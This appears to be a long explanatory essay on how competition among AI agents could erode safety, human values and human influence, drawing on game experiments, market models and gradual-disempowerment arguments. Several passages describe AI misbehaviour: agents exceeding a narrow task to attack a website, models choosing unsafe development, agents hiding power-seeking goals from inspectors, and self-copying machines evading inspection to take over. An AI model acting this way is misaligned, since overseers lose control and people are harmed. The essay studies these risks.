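In each round, both players secretly choose to develop safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is 50 per cent faster and brings a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead when it ends wins 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it acted unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

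In a race that lasts nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, each player gets 59 points if both are always safe, but can expect only about 7 if both are always unsafe. A player that acts unsafely just once against a rival that is always safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it. It can expect about 99 points, and its rival gets less than 9. Each player therefore has an incentive to act unsafely once, even though both do much better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

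Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. Among the seven models, the rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

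People also varied far more than copies of any one model did. If many companies handed such decisions to the same model, they would probably behave more alike than companies with human managers.

The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the models chose the unsafe option 50 to 98 percentage points more often. A model's default caution therefore offers limited protection if its owner is under pressure to win and can tell it to take more risks.

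It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't run this test on the seven models in the comparison. The people and the models never played each other, since the human results come from the earlier study. An accident in this game hurts only the winner, so the results can't show whether a model would hold back to protect its rival or the public.

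Owners could be similarly tempted to make their agents stubborn when bargaining. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better if their negotiator is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that it is easier to design a stubborn AI agent than to find a stubborn person. Suppose a sale would create $100 of benefit for a buyer and a seller to share. Telling an agent to accept no less than $60 of that would be profitable against a more flexible opponent, but if both sides do it, there is no sale and both get nothing.

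### When fast agents react alike

Agents can also do damage by reacting to one another too quickly. Suppose every 1 per cent fall in a share price leads trading programs to sell enough to push it down another *k* per cent. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*) per cent. The total fall is 2 per cent if *k* is 0.5 and 10 per cent if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the fall continues until something interrupts it. *k* is lower when programs have different strategies, because some buy when others sell, and higher when they all react in the same way.

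The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how this can happen even when each program does what its owner asked. American regulators traced much of it to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales of 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

Fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, so the selling program sold faster as volume rose. For example, if volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a 9 per cent target rises from 900 to 1,800, even if the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands.

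At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones share index was down by about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent. The futures price began to recover after the exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds. One trader stopping alone would have done little to end the crash, but the exchange could stop everyone at once. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, saying that his fake orders had also contributed to the crash.

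Markets for everyday goods could also start to reward speed. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where AI agents buy from other AI agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Sellers in such a market would have good reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better products.

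### What would change with more capable agents?

Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high without being told to, so a company can't assume that its own agent will compete just because nobody asked it to collude. But experiments with a few agents are a poor guide to how often this would happen across an economy, since changing a few words in the instructions or adding two more sellers can change the result.

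More capable agents could find it harder or easier to collude. They might discover the profitable price cuts that Q-learning agents missed, which would lower prices. Or they might learn to punish undercutting so effectively that no price cut would be profitable.

More capable agents could also make agreements that people can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read each other's source code before they act. In a prisoner's dilemma, such an agent could be programmed to cooperate only if the other agent's code is identical to its own. Two copies would cooperate even if they met only once, and neither owner could gain by changing the code, because the other agent would then stop cooperating. AI developers could use such agents to keep a promise to slow down, and shops could use them to keep prices high.

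Most of these experiments also limit what an agent can do. A pricing agent in a simulation can only choose prices, so it can't post fake reviews or break into a competitor's website. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also given a narrow task, but they went beyond it. An agent that does well in a pricing game may behave quite differently when it has access to the internet.

Good behaviour in one task doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested hiring an assassin to deal with marital trouble. Training an agent to win sales might also change how it behaves in other tasks. A company would therefore have to test the whole system it plans to use, with the same instructions, data and powers, and test it again whenever it changed any of them.

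## Can competition wear away what people value?

A company that tries out many AI agents and keeps whichever earns the most is selecting among the agents' values, even if it doesn't mean to. If agents that mislead customers earn slightly more, they will gradually replace the honest ones. Some writers fear that competition wears away almost everything people value in this way. The best-known version of the argument is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which gave El and Zou's experiment its title.

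### How the trap works

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, collects cases of competition that leaves everybody worse off. (Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Alexander borrows the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.) His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rivals compete for something, such as customers, land or votes.
2. A rival can get more of it by giving up something else that it values.
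3. Rivals who make the sacrifice do better. The others fall behind until they make it too or disappear.
4. Once all the remaining rivals have made the sacrifice, none of them is ahead, and all of them are worse off than before.
5. New opportunities for such sacrifices keep turning up.

The conclusion is that competition eventually destroys every value that somebody can trade for an advantage.

One of Alexander's examples is the competition for houses near good schools. Suppose 100 families, each with one parent in paid work, want the 60 houses near such a school. A couple who both take jobs can outbid the others, so the other families do the same, and soon nearly every family has two incomes. There are still only 60 houses, but they cost more, and parents spend less time with their children. If all the families had agreed to live on one income, the same number would have got a house.

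The argument leaves out that, in this example, house sellers gain from the higher prices, the second jobs produce goods and services, and many parents want to work anyway. The fourth step holds only if the prize is fixed, as the number of houses is here. It fails when bakers compete by getting up earlier, because the town gets more fresh bread.

The third step is also too strong for many markets. A family that keeps to one income survives and still has its evenings together, though it lives somewhere else, perhaps near a worse school.

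### What has held it back

By itself, the argument implies that life should already be miserable. Alexander gives four reasons why it isn't, and he expects technology to weaken at least three of them.

The first is spare resources. For the past few centuries, production has grown faster than the population, so people can afford things that don't help them compete. But this depends partly on people reproducing slowly. A digital worker could copy itself in minutes. If an economy could support a thousand times as many digital workers as it had, and their number doubled every month, they would use up the surplus in ten months.

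Physical limits also protect people. Even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let slaves eat and sleep. Drugs that replace sleep would weaken this protection, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep would leave such an owner no reason to keep the human worker alive.

Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, so competition often pushes them towards what people want. Better methods of persuasion could weaken this protection by making it cheaper to change what people want than to provide it. The protection would also weaken if people lost their income and control to AI.

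The last limit is coordination, which includes laws, treaties and social customs. Technology could strengthen it by making it easier for people to find allies and check on one another. But Alexander points out that the people who coordinate must also be stronger than those who refuse, and new weapons or untraceable money could help those who refuse.

### What an agreement can and can't fix

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) that Alexander's essay conflates two problems. One is *negative-sum competition*, which leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would. In an arms race, the two countries would rather both have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. An agreement to do this may be hard to reach or enforce, but nobody involved wants the waste, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology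 for making and checking commitments will help.

The other problem is that some values may be less useful for gaining power than others, even if nobody wastes anything. People who hold the more successful values then have no reason to sign an agreement, because they are winning.

Suppose two groups each own half the world's wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it. The first spends two percentage points of that return on leisure, art and looking after people who can't pay, so its wealth grows at 3 per cent a year. The second spends only one point on these things, so its wealth grows at 4 per cent. After *t* years, the second group has (1.04/1.03)^*t* times as much as the first.

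| Years | Slower group's share | Faster group's share | Slower group's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 times |
| 100 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 19 times |
| 500 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.6 million times |

The slower group has lost nearly all its influence over anything that depends on relative wealth, such as who owns the land or who would win a war, even though the faster group hasn't robbed or cheated anyone. The slower group is still enormously richer than it was, so it may not mind this if all it wants is more music and better hospitals.

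Such a gap is unlikely to last for 500 years, since families and countries change their habits over much shorter periods. If both groups grew at the same rate after the first century, the slower one would keep its 27.6 per cent share. The example shows how much a small difference matters if it persists, and software that copies its goals exactly might preserve such a difference better than parents do.

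### Can good values copy the winners?

The slower group could keep up by copying the faster one, spending less now and using its wealth for music and hospitals later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a more general assumption that whatever strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use a comparable one to gain about as much. The name comes from an argument about games, where "stealing" a strategy means using the other player's strategy oneself.

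People don't have to do the work themselves for this to succeed. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Similarly, people who could no longer compete as workers might still have AI agents that earned, negotiated and fought for them as well as anyone else's, and handed over the proceeds.

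Saving everything for later doesn't help people who care about their lives now, so Christiano suggests considering only the part of their preferences that concerns the long run. Suppose a fifth of the slower group's wealth belongs to people who save as much as the faster group does. After 500 years, the slower group would have about 17 per cent of the world's wealth instead of 0.8 per cent.

Christiano treats this kind of loss as a one-time setback that doesn't change the basic logic. Wei Dai, who debated the assumption with him in the comments, objects that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the future's potential value. In the example, the slower group's share falls from a half to about a sixth.

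Dai's other objection is that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle plan well enough to approve it, so an AI that always defers to its owner's short-term wishes would lose to one that plans freely. Christiano answers that the owner doesn't have to understand the whole plan and can simply tell the AI to gain resources and make sure the owner stays in charge of them. Dai thinks this instruction is much broader than the narrow tasks that made such an AI look safe in Christiano's earlier writing. Christiano denies that this hides a serious problem. The disagreement matters because an owner who can't follow what the AI is doing will also find it hard to tell whether they are still in charge of the resources.

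### Rivals that only want to grow

Copying works worst against an agent that wants only to grow. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", a label he later regretted because it makes them sound like pests. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would destroy it by copying the locust.

Agreements don't help either. Carlsmith compares locusts with an AI that wants to make as many paper clips as possible, a standard example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal. The paper-clip maker also needs material left at the end, so it would agree to stop wasting galaxies. Locusts would refuse because they only want to grow as fast as possible.

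The size of the locust's advantage depends on physics. Suppose two civilisations start far apart and expand towards each other at 98 and 99 per cent of the speed of light. When they meet, the faster one has covered 50.3 per cent of the distance, so its advantage is tiny if each can defend what it has settled. But if they start from the same planet, the faster one reaches every unclaimed star first. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure that defenders would have the advantage in space.

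He also lists less exotic ways in which good values could be at a disadvantage:

- Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while their rivals don't.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, so that using it defeats the purpose of winning.
- People who want to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness that an enemy can threaten.
- Some agents don't care whether their successors share their values, so they save the cost of making sure.
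- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Agents that don't stop to reflect may move sooner, even if they are making a mistake by their own standards.

Some of these happen already. A developer that skips its safety tests has the advantage of the last kind, for example.

But Carlsmith admits that his method is somewhat unfair. He can pick any rival from the space of possible values, so he can unsurprisingly find one with an advantage. Bad agents might also have fragile bodies to protect or refuse to lie. To show that good values are in real danger, one has to show that the rivals that would beat them are likely to arise.

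Agents that value money and power for their own sake might arise without anyone designing them. Money and power are useful for almost any goal, but an agent that values them for their own sake may pursue them more single-mindedly than one that wants them for something else. If owners keep copying whichever agents accumulate the most, they may be selecting for this trait. They would be less likely to do so if they also had to check what the agents did with the money.

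A world of locusts wouldn't necessarily be empty, since its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships and might well be conscious. Carlsmith compares it to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He still thinks people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition happen, because it could plausibly end very badly.

### From the stars to world government

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the locust argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He models colonists who land near a star, build up resources there, and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumes that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first can keep it, that colonies make their own decisions, and that colonists' values vary enough that every strategy gets tried.

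Suppose one in a hundred seeds survives the journey. A colony that waits long enough to launch 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies. A colony that launches only 100 seeds founds just one, but it launches earlier, so its descendants are further ahead. After many generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who left as soon as they could replace themselves. In Hanson's notation, if a colony launches *N* seeds and must launch *A* for one to survive, colonies at the frontier end up with *N* = *A*.

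If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, they hurry to catch up, so they don't settle down to build lasting civilisations either. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes what burns quickly and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *Space races*, a later study of interstellar settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work. If settlers flew straight to distant galaxies, there would be few. Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and he leaves coordination among colonies to future research. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

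The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people who have become software hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that do it better, until nobody conscious is left. In another, beings that spend time on humour, love and art lose out to beings that only work.

Bostrom considers the reply that evolution produced humour and art, perhaps because they showed off a healthy brain to possible mates. If they helped our ancestors to compete, they might help our descendants too. But software minds might be able to inspect each other's abilities directly, and would then no longer need humour or art to demonstrate them.

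His remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It wouldn't have to stop all competition, because it could change which behaviour is profitable, for instance by taxing agents that only grow and supporting those that do things worth doing. In the growth example, a tax of just under 1 per cent a year on the faster group's wealth would keep the two shares equal. But the singleton would have to start early, since after a century the faster group would own nearly three quarters of the wealth and might refuse to pay.

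### How much does competition really destroy?

Markets reward some of the values that Alexander argues they would destroy. Suppose a shop makes $10 on an honest sale and $40 by passing off a faulty product. Cheating earns an extra $30, but the customer never comes back. If she would have returned more than three times, honesty pays better, and the second step of Alexander's argument fails because giving up honesty brings no advantage.

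This protects only values that somebody can reward. The shop has a reason to treat regular customers well, but less reason to be kind to someone who will never have any money or to be honest about defects that customers can't detect. So competition may preserve plenty of cooperation among the strong while wearing away concern for the weak, which many people would count among the most important things to keep.

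People also keep a good deal of slack, meaning time and resources they don't use to get ahead. Families in rich countries could afford more children than their ancestors could, but they have fewer. Bostrom (2009) concludes that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, because evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour. At the growth rates he gives, about 3 per cent a year for output and just over 1 per cent for population, income per person doubles roughly every 35 years.

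Companies can have slack too. Anthropic delayed training its next model for several weeks during fierce competition and stayed in business. But the evidence of human slack is less reassuring for AI agents, because biological evolution is slow, while a company can replace all its agents in an afternoon.

Laws can stop competitors from gaining an advantage by sacrificing something people value. When factories could save money by employing children, those that refused had higher costs. A ban that applied to every factory removed the advantage, and the factories went on competing over price and quality. Governments could similarly ban the creation of agents whose only goal is growth, and leave everyone else free to pursue different values. Such a ban would need inspectors who could recognise these agents, which may be difficult if an agent that seeks power also has reason to hide that goal.

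A law also applies only where a government can enforce it. If factories abroad still employ children, they can undercut factories at home unless the government restricts imports. Alexander sees the same problem for an authoritarian state that tries to shut out competition, because foreign rivals without such limits would overtake it. He hopes instead for what he calls a Gardener, a power that protects human values everywhere, and thinks a superintelligent AI with the right values could be one.

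Acting on that hope would replace one danger with another. Bostrom (2006) acknowledges in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Carlsmith warns that people who ask for more control imagine their favourite version and may get a tyrannical or merely incompetent one. A power strong enough to suppress every dangerous rival could also suppress anyone who tried to correct its mistakes. When governments compete, people living under a bad one can at least compare it with others and sometimes leave.

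How much control people need depends on how far and fast a harmful competitor can spread. A town can limit shop hours by itself, and a country can ban child labour. Bostrom's singleton is needed only for a competitor that could start anywhere and outgrow everybody else before they could respond. Even then, several governments could each enforce the same ban at home and inspect one another, without any one ruling the rest. This would be less reliable than a singleton if one government cheated, but the others could still resist it.

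## Could an economy of AI agents stop serving people?

An ordinary market could also come to favour machines that only make more machines. Hadfield and Koh's bleakest example is a model from *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024). In the model, human consumption falls to zero even though people own all the firms and all the electricity and can unplug any machine.

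### Machines that copy themselves

In the model, machines use electricity to make new machines or goods for people. Each machine lasts one period, so it has to make one replacement to keep the number of machines steady. The supply of electricity is fixed. A machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines, and each new machine gets a copy of that software.

Suppose that *H* machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 400*H*/(*H* + 100) units of output, and that replacing each machine takes one unit of output. People get what is left. With 100 machines, output is 200 and people get 100, which is the most they can get. With 200 machines, output is 267 and people get 67. With 300 machines, output is 300 and people get nothing, because all of it goes into replacing machines.

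Now suppose a copying error creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy of themselves. If buyers can see exactly which software a machine runs, each variant has its own price, and the price of the fast copiers can fall to zero. A firm running them would be wasting electricity on worthless machines, so it would cut their power and the variant wouldn't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the variant sells for the same price, gets the same electricity and takes over.

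Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these two. Before buying a machine, people see a reading of how many copies its maker produced, with an error of at most *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their readings never exceed 1 + *a*, and any higher reading identifies a variant. Even if buyers destroy every machine with a higher reading, a variant that makes *h* copies still spreads if *h* times the probability that its reading is at most 1 + *a* is more than 1.

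Suppose the error is at most 10 per cent, and larger errors are steadily less likely. If a variant makes 5 per cent more copies, buyers will catch it 12.5 per cent of the time. It leaves 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, surviving copies and dies out. If a variant makes 1 per cent more copies, buyers will catch it only 0.5 per cent of the time. It leaves about 1.005 and spreads. As variants get subtler, the chance of catching them shrinks much faster than their advantage, so some variant will always be subtle enough to spread.

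Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is for machines to make nothing but machines, because no variant can then copy itself faster. In that outcome, people still own the firms and the electricity, but both are worthless.

### What the result depends on

The theorem doesn't show how long the takeover would take. At the rate in the example, a variant that started as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as the ordinary machines. That is 14,000 years if a generation lasts five years, but less than eight years for software that copies itself daily. If the readings were ten times as precise, the most successful variant would need about a hundred times as long. Inspection could therefore protect people for a very long time, even if it eventually fails.

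The proof also assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors approach their maximum size. If all errors up to 10 per cent were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1 per cent variant 5 per cent of the time, and it would die out. So not every imperfection is enough, although the probability does fall gradually for most kinds of measurement error.

A more doubtful assumption is that nobody can replace a machine's software. In practice, a company can install software from a master copy and check that the copies match, without understanding how the software works. A rule requiring this for every new machine would stop copying errors from building up. It wouldn't help if AI systems designed their own successors, since each generation would then be meant to differ from the last. Ely and Szentes give the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of what they have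 in mind.

Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. If a regulator made sellers record each machine's ancestry, buyers could average thousands of readings from the same line. The average of 10,000 independent readings is typically a hundred times as accurate as one reading, which would make a 1 per cent excess obvious. Buyers would still miss very subtle variants, but those would spread very slowly.

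*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests other changes to the model. One is to let costs rise as machines multiply. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because electricity is already scarce in the model and each extra machine adds less output. Another is to allow better remedies than destroying a variant once somebody detects it, such as contracts that keep sellers liable for what their machines' descendants do. Sellers would then have a reason to inspect machines more carefully than buyers can.

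### Selection by owners

Companies keep whichever AI systems earn the most, so selection matters even if those systems don't build their own successors. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will tend to favour selfish AI systems and could end in human extinction.

*The Selfish Machine*, a reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, points out that people do the selecting. They can choose docile and obedient systems, as breeders produced tame dogs from wolves, and a ruthless market doesn't have to change that. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went "feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a more recent paper in which biologists and an AI researcher say that AI systems that can evolve are already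 arriving.

The comparison with breeding is reassuring only for traits the breeder can see. A farmer can tell which dog bites, but a company that keeps its best-selling agent may not notice that the agent misleads customers. In Ely and Szentes' model, a buyer can't identify a machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Systems built on the same model can all fail at once, and people may then restore the helpful ones. Suppose the number of selfish systems doubles every year, while the number of helpful systems grows by only 80 per cent a year because they spend resources on people. After nine years, a shared fault destroys 99 per cent of both kinds, but people restore the helpful ones to a fifth of their number before the fault. There are then about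 40 times as many helpful systems as at the start, and about 5 times as many selfish ones.

If selfish systems could also restore themselves to a fifth of their earlier number, they would multiply about 100 times and outcompete helpful ones. Helpful systems therefore have the advantage only while AI depends on people for repairs and people can tell which systems are helpful. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions can erode. Checking AI systems costs money, and if everyone benefits from the checks, each person would rather let someone else pay for them. Punishing bad behaviour doesn't always solve the problem either, because if inspectors make mistakes and penalties are very heavy, systems that evade inspection may do better than systems that behave well.

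Even if selection keeps some helpful behaviour, it may not keep enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, people are safer if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, because AI then loses the people who repair it as the human population shrinks and so can't drive that population to zero.

### A wage below the cost of living

Perfectly obedient machines could still leave workers without an income. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until wages barely cover subsistence. If wages fell below that level, fewer workers would survive and labour would become scarce again, so wages would recover. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider whether advanced AI could bring back such a "Malthusian destiny". This time the machines would multiply. If workers disappeared, companies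 would run more AI, so wages wouldn't recover.

Suppose AI can do a clerk's whole job for $4,000 a month, and this cost halves every year. The clerk needs $1,500 a month to live, including $600 for rent and food. For the last column of the table, suppose also that AI halves the price of the clerk's other purchases every year.

| Year | Cost of AI that does the job | Cost of living at constant prices | Cost of living if AI makes other goods cheaper |
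|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,050 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $825 |
| 3 | $500 | $1,500 | $713 |

No employer will pay the clerk more than the AI costs. If prices stay constant, the clerk can't live on the wage by the second year. Cheaper goods postpone this by about a year, but they can't prevent it as long as rent and food cost $600 and the AI keeps getting cheaper. It would happen sooner if data centres and solar farms pushed up the price of land. A minimum wage of $1,500 wouldn't help the clerk, because the employer would use the AI instead.

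The clerk could look for other work, and economists often point out that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning a task where their disadvantage relative to AI is smallest. Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 letters or 100 designs a day, while a person can produce 20 letters or one design. The AI is better at both, but it gives up only 10 letters to make a design, while the person gives up 20. So the person should write letters and buy designs.

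If the AI system costs $100 a day to run and competition pushes prices down to cost, a letter sells for 10 cents and a design for $1. The person earns $2 a day from letters, which buys two designs, twice as many as they could have made themselves. This is the gain from trade that the theory predicts, but at the clerk's cost of living, they need $50 a day.

The theory compares trading with producing everything oneself, but it doesn't guarantee that either provides enough to live on. Someone without land can't fall back on growing their own food.

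People could still earn good wages if AI remained scarce. Suppose there were so few AI systems that each could earn $10,000 a day in medical research. If an AI system could write 1,000 letters a day, nobody would use it to write them for less than $10 each, so a person who writes 20 letters a day could earn up to $200. Such wages would last only until companies had built enough chips and power stations to bring AI's earnings down to its running costs. Some customers may also insist on a human nurse or musician, but those customers need an income too.

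Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the losers with taxes that don't discourage production. The usual example is a land tax, since it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Landowners would also be among the main winners if machines multiplied while the supply of land stayed fixed. But workers who were no longer needed would have to rely on a government to collect the tax and pass the money on.

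### Why companies and governments have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would keep doing this. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they couldn't function without human work. People visibly influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. The influence they have because their work is needed is easier to overlook, since no society has ever done without that work. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, which could happen without any AI system planning to seize power.

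In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies pay people because they need workers, and make what people want because workers have money to spend. A company that lets AI decide what to buy and whom to hire can move faster than one where a manager must approve each decision, and it also avoids payroll taxes and workplace rules. Young people may stop training for a profession years before AI can do the work, which would leave employers even more dependent on AI.

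Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain rich or get richer, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because supplying people is no longer profitable.

Culture has depended on people in another way. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief spreading no matter how many people it harmed.

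Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This modest example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but people wrote those stories because Sydney fascinated them, so it doesn't show that a pattern could spread without human interest.

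The argument is stronger for the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped to bring about public education and wider political rights. Rulers who live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. If its police and soldiers were also automated, there would be no people in the ranks to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expect a country's power to depend less on its population size and more on how many advanced AI chips it has.

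Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work. Most countries also support pensioners who will never work again, but pensioners can vote, and younger workers expect to need a pension themselves. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a government no longer needs some of its citizens' money or labour, but we can't infer from them whether institutions would survive if it needed almost nobody's.

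A healthy state might correct an economy that stops serving people, but economic power can also be used to influence the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and public opinion. If the state supports people by paying them an income, it also gains power over them, so this solution works only if the state continues to serve their interests.

### Factories with no human customers

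In a 2023 paper quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch and computer scientist Stuart Russell describe how part of the economy could detach from people altogether by forming a "production web". In their scenario, companies automate their management to work faster. They prefer to deal with other automated companies, because waiting for a human slows every trade. Eventually these companies can supply everything they need between them.

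For example, an automated mine might sell ore to an automated smelter, which sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. None of them needs a human worker or customer, so none loses business if it poisons a river that people drink from. Regulators could step in, but Critch and Russell imagine that people fail to agree on when to slow the process down or by how much.

In 2024, Critch put the chance of extinction through such a process at 50 per cent, on top of the other risks from AI, and thought most of this risk fell between 2030 and 2040. These estimates are his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

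The story doesn't explain why the mine's shareholders would go along with this. If the AI managers work for them, the mine should pay out its profits instead of endlessly buying robots, and shareholders who drink from the river should object. For the web to escape human control, the managers must be pursuing growth for its own sake, or the shareholders must be unable to tell what the managers are doing. Alternatively, each group of shareholders may fear that its company will fail if it stops expanding before the others do. That would be a coordination failure among the owners, and it could happen even if every machine followed its instructions.

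### What would have to go right

People without wages could live from capital. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, someone who needs $18,000 a year must own $360,000, and must have it before wages collapse. The investment has to keep paying for the rest of their life and be in companies that still make something people want. Their children will need investments too. In Ely and Szentes' model, everyone who owns capital is ruined.

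Owning capital may also not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, though, so this example supports the fear of relative disempowerment much more than that of absolute disempowerment.

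Taxes and transfers could provide income to people who own nothing. If AI makes the economy many times larger, a small share of output would be enough to support everybody. But every future government would have to keep paying, even if it no longer needed the recipients for anything. Countries might also cut taxes to attract AI companies. A tax on land would be less vulnerable to this competition than a tax on profits, because land can't move abroad.

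Another reply is that aligned AI agents would warn their owners, since an agent that understood what its owner wanted would be unlikely to stay silent while the owner lost control of the company. But the warning has to come while the owner can still act on it, and the agents have to stay aligned until then, even though companies may keep replacing them with more profitable ones. Lo and Zhao find that alignment established through control can erode once the controls end.

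A warning also has limited use for someone caught in a coordination failure. An agent might truthfully tell its owner that people will lose their influence if the company hands over more decisions, and that the company will go bankrupt if it refuses. The agent would be more useful if it could also help its owner reach a binding agreement with the other companies. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition.

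Voters could also insist on human control, which might mean requiring a person to approve important decisions or limiting what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues think such rules would mostly delay the problem, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. Countries that gave up growth to keep people in charge could fall behind countries that didn't. The rules would therefore have to cover the main economic powers and last for as long as AI could do the work more cheaply than people.

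Kulveit and colleagues worry that prosperity would keep people from noticing the danger until it was too late. This is plausible for relative disempowerment, because people who are getting richer may not notice or mind that they own a smaller share of everything. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs such as how much AI systems spend without supervision. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) similarly recommends measuring how people are faring separately from how well AI systems reproduce, since the two can move in opposite directions.

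Absolute disempowerment would be much easier to notice, because millions of people would lose their wages while still having votes. Their political influence would then depend heavily on which jobs AI takes first. A government would find it dangerous to ignore protests by unemployed office workers while people still make up the army, the police and the civil service. Ignoring those protests would be much easier if AI had already replaced the soldiers and officials.

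## Would property rights and contracts protect people?

Pensioners produce little and couldn't defend their savings by force, yet many live comfortably because other people respect their property. If AI replaced workers, soldiers and officials, everybody might come to depend on property rights in the same way. Some writers think these rights could protect people even if the AI systems didn't share human values, as long as people and AI systems shared a legal system.

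### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) recalls a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important for future robots to have the right values. He thought law mattered more. Someone who had to move abroad would look for a country with cheap goods, employers who valued their skills, and protection from thieves, rather than check how its people answered a survey about values. A strict vegetarian can live safely next door to a butcher because both rely on the same police and courts.

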